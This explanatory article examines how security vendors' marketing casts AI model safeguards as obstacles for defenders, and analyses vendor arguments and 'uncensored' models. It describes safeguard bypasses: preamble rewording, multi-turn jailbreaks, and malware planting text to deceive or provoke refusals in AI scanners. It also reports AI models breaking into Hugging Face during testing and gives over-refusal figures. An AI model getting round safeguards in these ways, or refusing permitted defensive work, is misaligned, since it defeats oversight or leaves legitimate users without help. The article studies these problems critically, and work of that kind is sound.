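# How security vendors' marketing presents AI model safeguards as obstacles

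## What are model safeguards, and what do security vendors sell around them?

Model safeguards, or guardrails, are measures that limit what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will do for its user. Developers train some of them into the model and build others around it. Safeguards cause particular trouble in cybersecurity, where most knowledge is dual-use (useful for both attack and defence), so limits aimed at criminals also restrict defenders. Many security vendors tell buyers in their marketing that safeguards hold defenders back while leaving attackers unrestricted, and they offer products to buyers who agree.

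Defenders and attackers can ask a model the same question, which makes it hard to block only the attackers. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026), a website on application security, asked Anthropic's AI programming tool, Claude Code, about a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that targeted Claude Code and stole access tokens. The writer wanted to know which files the worm searched, how it encoded what it took and which servers received the data. Claude Code returned a policy notice with a link to a programme for verified security professionals. An analyst needs these details about the worm to learn whether it has reached a company's machines and which addresses to block. Somebody building a copy needs them too, and has no reason to word the question differently.

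The type of task requested doesn't always show whether a request is harmless. In its rules for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic classes malware reverse engineering (taking a malicious program apart to see what it does) as benign, but malware debugging or modification as prohibited. An analyst who repairs a broken sample so that it will run in a laboratory is doing both. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be the start of a patch or of a break-in. Telling these uses apart requires knowing who is asking and with whose permission, and the text of a request seldom proves either.

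### The layers of a hosted model

Providers layer their safeguards, expecting each to fail some of the time. The innermost safeguard is refusal, in which the model declines to do all or part of what a user asked. A developer usually writes a policy and then trains the model on examples based on it. Whether the model refuses can depend on how the request is worded. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three leading models received two requests for the same actions, which amounted to collecting passwords from cloud storage and clearing the logs. The requests differed only in their preamble, but all three models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose basing the decision on technical substance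 instead: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

Classifiers are automated checks, separate from the model, that read requests or answers and flag those in a restricted category. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, records that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described running them on live traffic. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted security requests into four groups. It meant the classifiers to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (an authorised attack on a client's systems to find weak points) and writing exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a way in). Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find,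 was mostly acceptable in principle, though the classifiers still stopped a large share of it. Log analysis, patching and incident response counted as benign. The limits can change between versions. According to Logan Kelly, on the blog of the vendor Waxell, the later Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them.

Instead of refusing a flagged request, a provider can hand it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, a figure that covers all users, not just those doing security work. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) also lists rerouting among the company's measures. Fallback is milder than a refusal, but it gives a security team the weaker model for the questions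 on which it may most want the stronger one.

Some misuse shows only across many requests that look harmless individually, so providers monitor accounts as well as messages. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch such attacks. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company can temporarily suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business customer has not given each end user a separate identifier, the suspension can cover the whole organisation. Customers can appeal, and OpenAI acknowledges that legitimate research and defence will occasionally be flagged. This matters more to a security firm than to most customers, because its ordinary traffic resembles the misuse that providers look for.

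The outermost layer, trusted access, relaxes the other safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. The provider learns from these checks who is asking, which it can't tell from the request alone. OpenAI warns approved customers that they may still meet system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, and model-level refusals, where the model replies but declines to help. Sales texts tend to call both of these "refusals", although they behave very differently once a buyer moves the model onto its own machines.

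### What survives when the weights are public

Everything above describes a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and which customers use over the internet under the provider's rules. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that once a model's weights are released, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, and a modest amount of further training can undo it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so it was not written by opponents of openness. Sellers and hobbyists call a model with its refusals removed, or never trained in, an uncensored model.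 The classifiers, the fallback, the account monitoring and the identity checks all depend on users reaching the model through the developer, which they no longer have to do. The developer can publish a guard model, an add-on classifier, along with the weights. That prevents some accidents and deters unskilled users, but whoever runs the model can turn it off. The developer also cannot recall the copies or push a repair to all of them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

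A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers may put its own classifiers in front of it, so "open-weight" does not always mean unguarded. A developer can also use trusted access before it publishes the weights, though not afterward. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and finally published the weights.

Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences available, since nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. They cite studies that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. But defence is closely related to attack, so a model that had never learned how software fails would be poor at helping people fix it.

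### The two errors

Every safeguard that sorts requests can go wrong in two ways.

| | The request is legitimate | The request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The safeguard blocks or diverts it** | False positive: a defender loses time or gets a weaker answer | Correct block |
| **The model answers it** | Correct answer | False negative: an attacker gets help |

A classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the provider chooses the threshold, the score at which blocking starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 security requests are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate requests, or 198. The provider then lowers the threshold to catch more of the harmful requests. Now the classifier catches 99, but it also blocks 10% of the legitimate requests, or 990. Lowering the threshold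 reduces misses and increases false alarms, but it doesn't make the classifier any better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

Even at the first threshold, the safeguard blocks more than twice as many defenders as attackers. When harmful requests are rare, most of the people a safeguard blocks may be innocent even if it works tolerably well. Complaints from blocked users, even sincere ones, therefore cannot show on their own that a threshold is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on how much harm each missed request would do.

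In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

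A better classifier partly avoids this trade-off because it separates harmful requests from legitimate ones more accurately. In the invented example, it might catch the same 99 harmful requests while blocking 1% of the legitimate ones, or 99 instead of 990. The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from another field. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, compared two systems that guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tuned both to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. The older system checked requests and answers separately, while the newer one read each answer together with its request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the newer. That is about half the rate for the same number of false alarms, though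 a count of two is too small to support a firm conclusion. A further version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original design, and resisted attacks best of all the systems tested.

Safeguards may be harder to get right for security than for weapons, because much more everyday security work resembles prohibited work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the company retrained the classifier, but the company had also rewritten the rules to exempt benign uses in detail, so part of the drop may come from the rules covering less. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, but a count of blocked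 requests can't show that.

### Who sells what

A firm whose product runs on an open-weight or uncensored model gains most directly when buyers think built-in safeguards are too strict, because fewer refusals are much of what it offers. Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* argues for such products on the grounds that security teams must test their own defences, a model that refuses to look for flaws can't help with that, and adversaries already have uncensored models. If buyers think safeguards are too weak, the firm has less to gain and may have to explain why its own product has so few. Some of its selling points are unrelated to refusals, since defenders can inspect and adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own infrastructure, where sensitive data can stay in-house. A buyer might choose the product for these reasons alone.

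Vendors of add-on guardrails and monitoring benefit most when buyers think a model's built-in safeguards are too weak or outside their control. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the advisory firm Forrester, gives these vendors a sales argument by describing the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but do not operate. Vendors can also profit when customers find the safeguards too strict. A customer who leaves a hosted model because it refuses too much loses the provider's classifiers and may want to buy a replacement, which can also block too little or too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight guard model, starts from written rules that name both the behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to preserve, such as defensive analysis.

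Strict safeguards slow down penetration testers, incident responders and others who build services on hosted models, and the provider's rules affect their contracts. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to customers, and the programme does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. Such firms want looser limits chiefly for themselves, because an approved firm profits when its unapproved rivals face strict limits. ITPro lists Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, which all sell security products, among the partners with early access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model line. If people believe safeguards are too weak, these firms may gain customers who fear attack, but they can also lose access to the models. In June 2026, after the Amazon report, the US government put export controls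 on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone for more than two weeks.

AI companies also sell security tools and access to their models. OpenAI explained its safeguards in the same post that announced wider testing of Aardvark, a tool that scans code for flaws and proposes patches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the company sells one underlying model under two names. Fable is for everyone and has strong security and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that pass Anthropic's checks. If buyers think a company's safeguards are too strict, it loses business. In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.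 If buyers think the safeguards are too weak, the company risks its reputation and invites regulation. But describing how dangerous a model would be without safeguards also advertises the model and makes verified access more desirable. Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, which counts against the crudest suspicion, that it emphasises danger in order to charge more for verified access.

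Some safeguards also protect the company that imposes them. Fable 5 came with a classifier against distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic says it worries that others could release models trained this way without safeguards, but those models would also compete with Anthropic's own. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also restricted help with developing frontier language models, and that it apologised and agreed to make that restriction visible to users.

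## Which arguments recur in vendors' writing?

Four texts from 2026 set out the complaint about safeguards at length. David J. Bianco wrote *The safety penalty* (August) for Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the networking and security company Cisco. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* (July) is by World Wide Technology (WWT), which designs and installs technology for large organisations. *Refused at the Worst Moment* is by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *When AI safety constrains defenders more than attackers* (March) appeared in CSO Online, a trade magazine for security managers. These texts are enough to show how the argument works, but too few to establish how many vendors make it.

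| Publisher | What it sells | Main claim | Evidence offered | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos (David J. Bianco) | Threat intelligence and, through Cisco, security products, including guardrails for AI | Refusals cost defenders time and attackers nothing, and hosted models no longer make up for it | The Hugging Face incident; the availability of open-weight models with few restrictions | Each organisation sets its own safeguards and keeps a model that won't refuse |
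| WWT | Technology integration and security services | Refusals obstruct defenders, stop few determined attackers, and give attackers something to trigger on purpose | The Hugging Face incident; reports of malware written to provoke refusals; the CSO Online article | Apply for trusted access now, and have a self-run model ready |
| Zenity | Security for AI agents | Safeguards slowed the defenders and not the attacker; checks on single actions miss attacks made of permitted steps | The Hugging Face incident | Keep a vetted open-weight model ready, tighten permissions, and monitor whole sequences of actions |
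| CSO Online | Journalism | Safeguards can't recognise authorised security work, while attackers get around them | Published tests of safeguards; examples of criminal tools; general accounts of refused requests | Verify professionals, and judge who is asking and why |

The four are less independent than they look, because three of them rely on the same event. AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and hosted models then refused to help its staff analyse the break-in. WWT also cites CSO Online as having documented the problem, but the magazine's article contains no count of refusals. The writers also give different accounts of Hugging Face's response. Bianco writes that switching to an open-weight model delayed it, while WWT's author writes that the switch turned days of work into hours. Both could be right if the switch took time and the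 analysis then went quickly, but neither writer makes this distinction.

### The Talos essay, step by step

Bianco's essay is compact, which makes its logic easy to check:

1. Refusals by hosted models cost defenders time.
2. Attackers pay no such cost.
3. Hosted models no longer lead by enough to make the cost worthwhile.
4. So each organisation should have the final say over what its AI may do, which Bianco calls operational sovereignty.

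**Burden on defenders.** Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction that safeguards meant for the general public cause in security work. A model might refuse to unscramble a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, so the analyst has to do the job by hand, perhaps in the middle of an attack. The Cisco Talos essay gives only one case, Hugging Face, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

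The same company published better evidence in the same week. In Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter*, researchers gave AI models 80,054 simulated log records (traces of activity on computers and networks) and asked whether the data were real or synthetic. The task uses much the same techniques as investigating a break-in. The researchers had meant to include Anthropic's Fable, but its safeguards blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, so they left it out. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify log analysis as benign. The researchers' account was approved under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but an Anthropic help page describes the programme as one for its Opus models, so the approval may have made little or no difference with Fable.

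The same test is also evidence against a general "penalty" on hosted models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, another hosted model, produced complete results in all five rounds at every reasoning setting, though Cisco Talos allowed some retries. Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals at the low and medium settings, then one, four and five at successively higher settings. The time a team loses seems to depend heavily on which model it buys and how it runs that model, but Bianco writes about cloud models as if they were all alike.

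**No cost to attackers.** Bianco gives two reasons for this premise in the Cisco Talos essay. The first, given without a source, is that state-sponsored groups banned by providers moved to models they run themselves. The second is that anybody can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models that refuse less than Western hosted ones do. Both models are available, but that doesn't make them free to use. Later in the essay, Bianco says a defender who runs a model privately must pay for scarce chips, a large upfront outlay, and specialist staff. An attacker who does the same has the same expenses, unless he rents or steals the computing power. So an attacker can probably avoid refusals, but "none of this penalty" leaves out what he pays to do so.

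Bianco writes that a few months earlier, hosted models were so much better than open-weight ones at reasoning and writing code that their safeguards were worth accepting. Since then, according to Bianco, open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and the safeguards on hosted models have tightened. Bianco cites no benchmark, but others make similar estimates. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, a post in a personal newsletter, puts open-weight models only a few months behind, and IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* says GLM-5.2 matches Anthropic's Mythos in benchmarks.

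Even if those estimates are right, they don't show whether an open-weight model does better on a security team's own tasks than a hosted model that sometimes refuses. At the current pace of progress, a few months can mean a large gap in capability. Cisco Talos was well placed to compare the two, but all 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting in its test came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Safeguards did tighten with Fable 5, but Fable 5.2 blocked fewer requests in early tests, so the trend Bianco described in August was not settled.

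**The remedy.** If all three premises hold, defenders need some way past refusals, but not necessarily the final say, because trusted access is another way past them. Bianco never mentions this option in the Cisco Talos essay, which is odd given that Talos had an account in Anthropic's programme. Its parent company, an early Mythos partner, also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Cisco's *Shields up*. Perhaps the log test had made Talos doubt the value of verified access, but Bianco doesn't argue this.

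He has one reason that verified access would not address. Providers change their policies and update their models, sometimes without telling anyone, so a procedure that worked last week may stop working. This would be a problem even if today's safeguards never blocked a legitimate request. It is the essay's best argument for giving customers control, and it has little to do with the safety penalty.

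### The moves, and where they come apart

Five arguments recur in these texts and similar ones. Writers tend to present them as one, although each needs different evidence and some support conflicting conclusions.

All four share the handicap argument, which is that safeguards slow defenders and leave attackers free. But many other things slow defenders too. CSO Online itself mentions procurement rules and compliance duties. Kara Sprague, chief executive of the security company HackerOne, told IT Brew that attackers had the advantage in 2025 largely because they face fewer barriers to adopting AI, and gave corporate governance as an example. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) reports a similar view from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Defenders wait for someone to approve a budget, find a window for patching or sign off a firewall change, and no AI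 product will do these things for them. If that is right, a model that never refused would remove only part of the handicap, and possibly a small part.

One recurring argument is that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage to attackers, so defenders need better access to capable AI. Bianco asks that a security team's AI be "at least on par" with its adversaries'. WWT's author wants vetted defenders to have an advantage, and refers to work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on "differential access", the idea of favouring defence by choosing who gets the most capable models. These demands lead to different policies. A defender can reach parity by downloading the same model an attacker has already downloaded. An advantage requires capabilities that attackers can't get, so the WWT position depends on safeguards that continue to restrict access.

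Writers within Cisco's corporate group disagree about whether attackers and defenders are unequal. In *Separating AI Hype from Reality for Defenders and Adversaries*, written for Splunk, which Cisco owns, Davis argues that both sides have the same models and that defenders have the advantage because they have the data on their own systems. Davis also argues that language models do not discover unknown flaws, but OpenAI's models have since found one on their way to Hugging Face. The argument about data doesn't depend on that claim.

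The inevitability argument is that capability will spread whatever anyone does. Saxe calls restriction a losing battle and doubts that the United States and China could cooperate well enough to win it. Jeff Crume, an engineer quoted by IBM, uses the same phrase but says the battle is still worth fighting. Of the four main texts, Bianco's comes closest to making this argument. WWT's author recommends programmes that keep ransomware blocked for everyone, which suggests that the author sees some value in restriction.

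Some vendors make the bolder claim that safeguards help attackers. Bianco makes a mild version of it in Cisco Talos' newsletter *Sorry, I can't help with that*, arguing that a refusal can stall an automated investigation and that the attacker may use the time to finish. WWT's author makes a stronger version, claiming that malware writers now plant text in their files so that an AI scanner will refuse to read them, and so use the safeguard to hide their malware.

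The evidence for this is mixed. The first sample WWT's author cites, which the security company Check Point found in 2025, contained an instruction to call the file harmless. This was an attempt to deceive the model and involved no refusal. Cloudflare reports detection accuracy as low as 12%, but that figure covers both planted notices and a separate method of concealment, so it doesn't show how much refusals contributed. The most direct support comes from researchers at Palo Alto Networks, who list deliberately triggering refusals among techniques seen in real attacks. WWT's author also advises readers to pair AI analysis with conventional scanning tools, which would make the trick less effective without changing the safeguards.

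The argument for customer control is the least tied to security. *The Cloud AI Trap*, from another security vendor, Alias Robotics, warns that a team relying on cloud AI is subject to the provider's availability and usage limits, and may lose track of where its data goes. Bianco separates that concern about data from his own, which is who decides what the model may do. Booth (2026) reports in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* that this question has become a dispute between professions.

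### Hirschman's three kinds of objection

The economist Albert Hirschman noticed that people who oppose reforms keep returning to a few forms of argument. His 1988 lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, covered one of them, the perverse effect, and his 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, covered three. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) summarises perversity as the argument that a reform would worsen the problem it is meant to solve, futility as the argument that it would not reduce the problem, and jeopardy as the argument that it would endanger some other goal or value. A writer in The New York Review of Books applies the scheme to gun control, whose opponents argue both that restrictions increase violence and that they do nothing to save lives. The argument over safeguards closely resembles this one, including the claim that rules bind only the people who obey them.

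The futility argument suits the vendors' case well. WWT's author writes that the safeguard was never going to affect the attackers, because they use models without one. Put that absolutely, the argument is easy to challenge. The same author cites an espionage campaign from late 2025 that Anthropic was able to disrupt because the attackers were using Claude, a hosted model with safeguards. CSO Online describes criminal tools built on xAI's Grok, which also has a provider behind it. Safeguards evidently can reach some attackers, though these examples don't show how many.

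The claim that refusals help malware hide is an argument from perversity. The clearest argument from jeopardy is Bianco's, in Cisco Talos' newsletter. He has long held that defenders have a built-in advantage, because an intruder must escape notice at every step and a defender needs to notice only once. In the newsletter he writes that badly designed safeguards are eroding that advantage. This is close to Hirschman's wording, quoted in *Reactionary rhetoric*, that the reform endangers "some previous, precious accomplishment".

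The argument that safeguards handicap defenders is harder to classify, because it depends on what the safeguards are for. If their purpose is to stop a model from helping criminals, the hours defenders lose are damage to something else, which makes this a jeopardy argument. If their purpose is to make computer systems safer, the lost hours work against that purpose, which makes it a perversity argument. The writers rarely specify which purpose they mean, and the second reading makes the AI companies look considerably worse.

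The futility and perversity arguments can both be true of safeguards, though in most debates they conflict, since a measure can hardly do nothing and also do a lot of harm. Safeguards affect both attackers and defenders, and they could fail to stop most attackers while hindering many defenders.

Hirschman's scheme fits the other arguments poorly. Control by the customer is a claim about authority rather than a prediction about effects, so someone could hold it while agreeing that the provider's safeguards work perfectly. Adversary symmetry is a standard for what defenders ought to have. Inevitability overlaps with futility, but it is just as close to the habit Hirschman found among progressives of arguing that history was on their side and resistance was pointless. The scheme also has a more basic mismatch, because Hirschman was describing people who wanted to stop a reform, whereas WWT and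 CSO Online want to introduce one that would better check who is asking.

Classifying an argument as perversity, futility or jeopardy does not refute it. A hostile writer in Mises Review, defending free-market economics, complained that Hirschman had elaborately classified his opponents' arguments instead of answering them. The complaint is fair, since some measures do backfire and others achieve nothing. But the categories show what would have to be measured. Testing a futility argument requires knowing how many attackers use guarded models and how hard it is for them to switch to others, while a jeopardy argument depends on how much work defenders lose. A perversity argument requires both measurements, because it is about the balance between the effects on attackers and defenders.

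### The opposite pitch

Security companies, including Cisco, also sell products by claiming that a model's built-in safeguards are too weak. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) counts harmful and deceptive answers among the threats from AI systems, along with attempts to manipulate a model through what it reads. *A HAL 9000 Survival Guide* (2025), a slide deck on how Cisco can help secure AI, lists toxicity, misalignment and prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into a model's input) among the risks. Cisco's answer is AI Defense, a product that includes guardrails customers place around their models.

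Cisco tells buyers both that safeguards refuse too much and that they stop too little. Both claims can be true, since the same safeguard can block an analyst and fail to stop a patient attacker. Both pitches encourage buyers to add their own controls, and Cisco sells controls of that kind. Bianco advises buyers who think the provider's safeguards are too strict to run a model that refuses little and put their own controls around it. Buyers who think the safeguards are too weak also have reason to add their own controls.

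Bianco's Cisco Talos essay doesn't advertise any Cisco product, and the hosting services he names belong to other companies. Cisco, which has partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, could also lose out if angry customers abandoned hosted models. Splunk's *Cybersecurity AI vs General LLMs* argues instead that general-purpose models are too shallow for security work, which would be a reason to buy a specialised model whether or not the general one refuses.

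A CSO Online article complains both that attackers get past AI safeguards and that AI systems refuse penetration testers and others, but the link between the complaints is weak because they probably concern different safeguards. For the first complaint, the article cites two pieces of research. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI, got past a set of guardrails that OpenAI had published for developers. Cisco researchers got past the safety training of open-weight models in about 60% of attempts on average when they spread a request over several messages, and in 92.78% for one model. Most of the refusals in the second complaint presumably come from large hosted services with several layers of protection, which neither piece of research tested.

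The Cisco figures also bear on Bianco's remedy of switching to an open-weight model to escape refusals. Cisco's own researchers found such models easy to manipulate, so a team that switches would need other protection, as well as hardware and staff, before letting the model act on live systems. Bianco would probably agree, since he wants organisations to build their own limits.

Zenity combines the two pitches more neatly. Its author opens with the refusals at Hugging Face, then argues that none of the more than 17,000 actions recorded in the attack was a violation by itself, and that the harm came from their sequence. The author attributes both problems to missing context, since the filter judges a request without knowing who sent it and the monitor doesn't take earlier actions into account. The diagnosis is reasonable, but Zenity sells the monitoring that would follow from it, and the page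 ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

### What the writers concede, and who agrees with them

None of the four texts argues for having no safeguards. Bianco accepts that they make sense in ordinary business use and may help control AI agents. WWT's author calls the OpenAI incident the clearest demonstration yet of how capable a model is at attacking without its refusals, "which is precisely why those refusals exist". Zenity's author notes approvingly that Hugging Face complained to the model providers but did not treat its complaint as an argument against guardrails. CSO Online acknowledges that the safeguards reflect legitimate concerns about misuse.

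Given these concessions, the dispute is fairly narrow and concerns who sets the limits and how a provider can recognise someone it ought to trust. But the concessions are repeated less reliably than the complaint. A week after Bianco's essay, the company summarised it for newsletter readers in Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Bianco had written that open-weight models had closed "most of" the reasoning gap, and that defenders were "increasingly" paying for restrictions without getting an edge in return. The summary omits both qualifiers, along with the statement that safeguards should remain under the organisation's control. WWT's article likewise makes the case for safeguards over several paragraphs, then closes by calling for an end to restrictions on the defender.

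People outside the vendors' marketing departments make several of the same arguments. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that guardrails hinder legitimate defenders as well as researchers who study attack techniques. Both groups have an interest too, but as users who want a tool that works. Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, describes the same asymmetry, which it calls "safety-induced denial-of-service". Scale's business does not depend on persuading security teams to leave hosted models.

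Saxe, whose newsletter post advertises no product, argues for symmetry and inevitability more bluntly than any of the vendors. But he also wants providers to keep monitoring their users, detecting abuse and responding quickly. He thinks attackers avoid hosted models partly because dedicated teams watch for them there, which implies that one layer of safeguards already works. He is also much calmer than Bianco, pointing out that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years and have not transformed their operations. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can examine their own software before releasing it.

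A different objection comes from the AI safety community, which usually favours safeguards. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that* (simeon_c, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that training a model to withstand every clever attempt at misuse may also make it behave erratically around anything close to the forbidden subject. In Hirschman's terms this is a jeopardy argument, or a perversity argument if erratic behaviour counts as a safety failure. The post builds on a single incident involving simeon_c's cofounder, and its explanation is speculative. If the explanation is right, customers who pass every identity check would still have the problem, because it would come from the model's training and not from the rules about who may use it.

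## Is it censorship when a model refuses a security request?

Companies that sell models without refusals often call other models "censored". The word fits a refusal to discuss a politician much better than a refusal to write attack code, though some security refusals fall between the two. People use the word for both partly because of its origin.

### How "uncensored" became a selling point

In his 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford explained why he was publishing open-weight models without their refusals. He first conceded that it is good if a public chatbot won't teach people to make bombs or drugs, but he objected to where open models got their limits. Their makers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers, so the models had picked up ChatGPT's refusals, along with what Hartford called a "liberal and progressive political bias". As evidence of the bias, he linked to pages from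 the Brookings Institution, Fox News and the New York Post, among others.

Hartford gave four reasons for wanting uncensored models. He argued that every culture, party and faith should have a model that suits it, and that limits obstruct legitimate uses, such as writing dark novels, erotic role-play and satisfying curiosity. He also argued that people should decide what their own computers do, and that anyone who wants to build their own limits needs an unrestricted model to start from. Security work isn't among his reasons. Hartford tried to remove biased answers as well as refusals, and one reader asked whether he would just be replacing one bias with another.

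Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces criminals' use of the word "uncensored" to July 2023, when forum advertisements offered WormGPT as an "uncensored" alternative that would help with any illegal activity. After bad press, the sellers protested, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" (A black hat is a criminal hacker.) The developer told Krebs on Security (2023) that he had banned several subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, but the account promoting WormGPT was still telling forum users that the tool would write malware most antivirus products would miss.

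WhiteRabbitNeo, the best-known security product sold as uncensored, appeared in December 2023. Its founder, Migel Tissera, thought that somebody needed to build an AI for offensive security and that doing so publicly would bring some accountability to a "dark art". He repeated this in Williams's announcement, *Kindo, the pioneering AI Access Security Broker (AIASB), has acquired WhiteRabbitNeo*. Kindo sells a platform on which companies run AI agents for security and IT work.

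In SecurityWeek's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, Kindo's Andy Manoske said the model "must be uncensored" to find flaws and write exploits for them, and that adversaries could use it just as well. He compared it to Metasploit, an open-source toolkit of exploits that drew considerable hostility when it first appeared. SecurityWeek's writer agreed, recalling that attackers could write their own exploits as fast as Metasploit supplied them, while testers got a quick way to check their own systems. The writer gave no figures for this, and a toolkit of ready-made exploits differs from a model that writes new ones.

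Manoske also said that WhiteRabbitNeo is meant to write exploits that are hard to disguise, because genuine testers don't need to hide from security software. That limits what the model does for its user, so even this uncensored model seems to have had a safeguard.

Kindo kept the word "censorship" through later versions. *Introducing WhiteRabbitNeo V3* (Vann, 2025) promised help "without moralizing or refusing crucial tasks". Kindo then renamed the model Deep Hat and made it proprietary, but Kindo's *Deep Hat v2* still lists avoiding "model censorship, prompt by prompt" as part of the mission.

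Criminal sellers also use the label "uncensored". SC Media's *GhostGPT offers AI coding, phishing assistance for cybercriminals* describes a tool marketed as "uncensored AI", whose sellers promised to keep no logs. The criminal and security markets also overlap. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, from 2025, describes WhiteRabbitNeo as an uncensored model popular among cybercriminals. A year later Bianco, writing for the same company, advised defenders to keep a model that won't refuse. Both can be right, because criminals and defenders can use the same tool, but a buyer can't tell from the label which group a product is meant for.

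10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored open-weight model. General chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. 25% of the applications were explicitly malicious, and the rest could be used for legitimate or malicious purposes. An AI model classified the applications and nobody checked its accuracy, so these percentages are approximate. Hartford's Dolphin models powered 30% of the applications.

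### Kindo's case against "AI model censorship"

Kindo makes the argument most fully in an article on its website, which defines AI model censorship as "restricting or filtering what an AI system can say or do". This definition covers every safeguard described so far, including any that work perfectly.

Kindo's article grants that censorship stops models from helping amateurs write malware, reduces hate speech and misinformation, and gives society time to adapt. It even gives guardrails more credit than its evidence supports. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT gave hostile groups only limited help, which they could also get from tools without AI. Kindo calls this a success for censorship, but OpenAI would have found the same thing if the models of the time couldn't have helped attackers much even without guardrails.

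The definition groups too many different things together. Kindo's examples of censored output include computer viruses, leaks of personal data, hate speech and conspiracy theories. Treating misuse prevention and the moderation of political speech as one practice encourages readers who distrust companies' judgment about political truth to distrust their judgment about malware too. But a company could be biased about politics and sensible about malware, or the reverse.

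Kindo executive Ken Kato wrote in *What is an Uncensored Model*, an article on Security Boulevard, that as an artist and musician he associates censorship with being silenced, but that "AI censorship isn't about stifling a voice". He said it stops models from giving out information that could cause harm, though he continued to call it censorship.

Kindo makes four arguments for uncensored models. One is that security research depends on testing limits, so researchers should have unrestricted tools, with education and responsible-use agreements to manage the risk. Such agreements mainly restrain people who intend to keep them. Another argument is that an uncensored model multiplies what ethical hackers can do. Kindo's example is WhiteRabbitNeo, which anyone could download. Kindo says the gain outweighs the risk "provided the users are the good actors", but the dispute is mostly about whether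 a provider can establish that.

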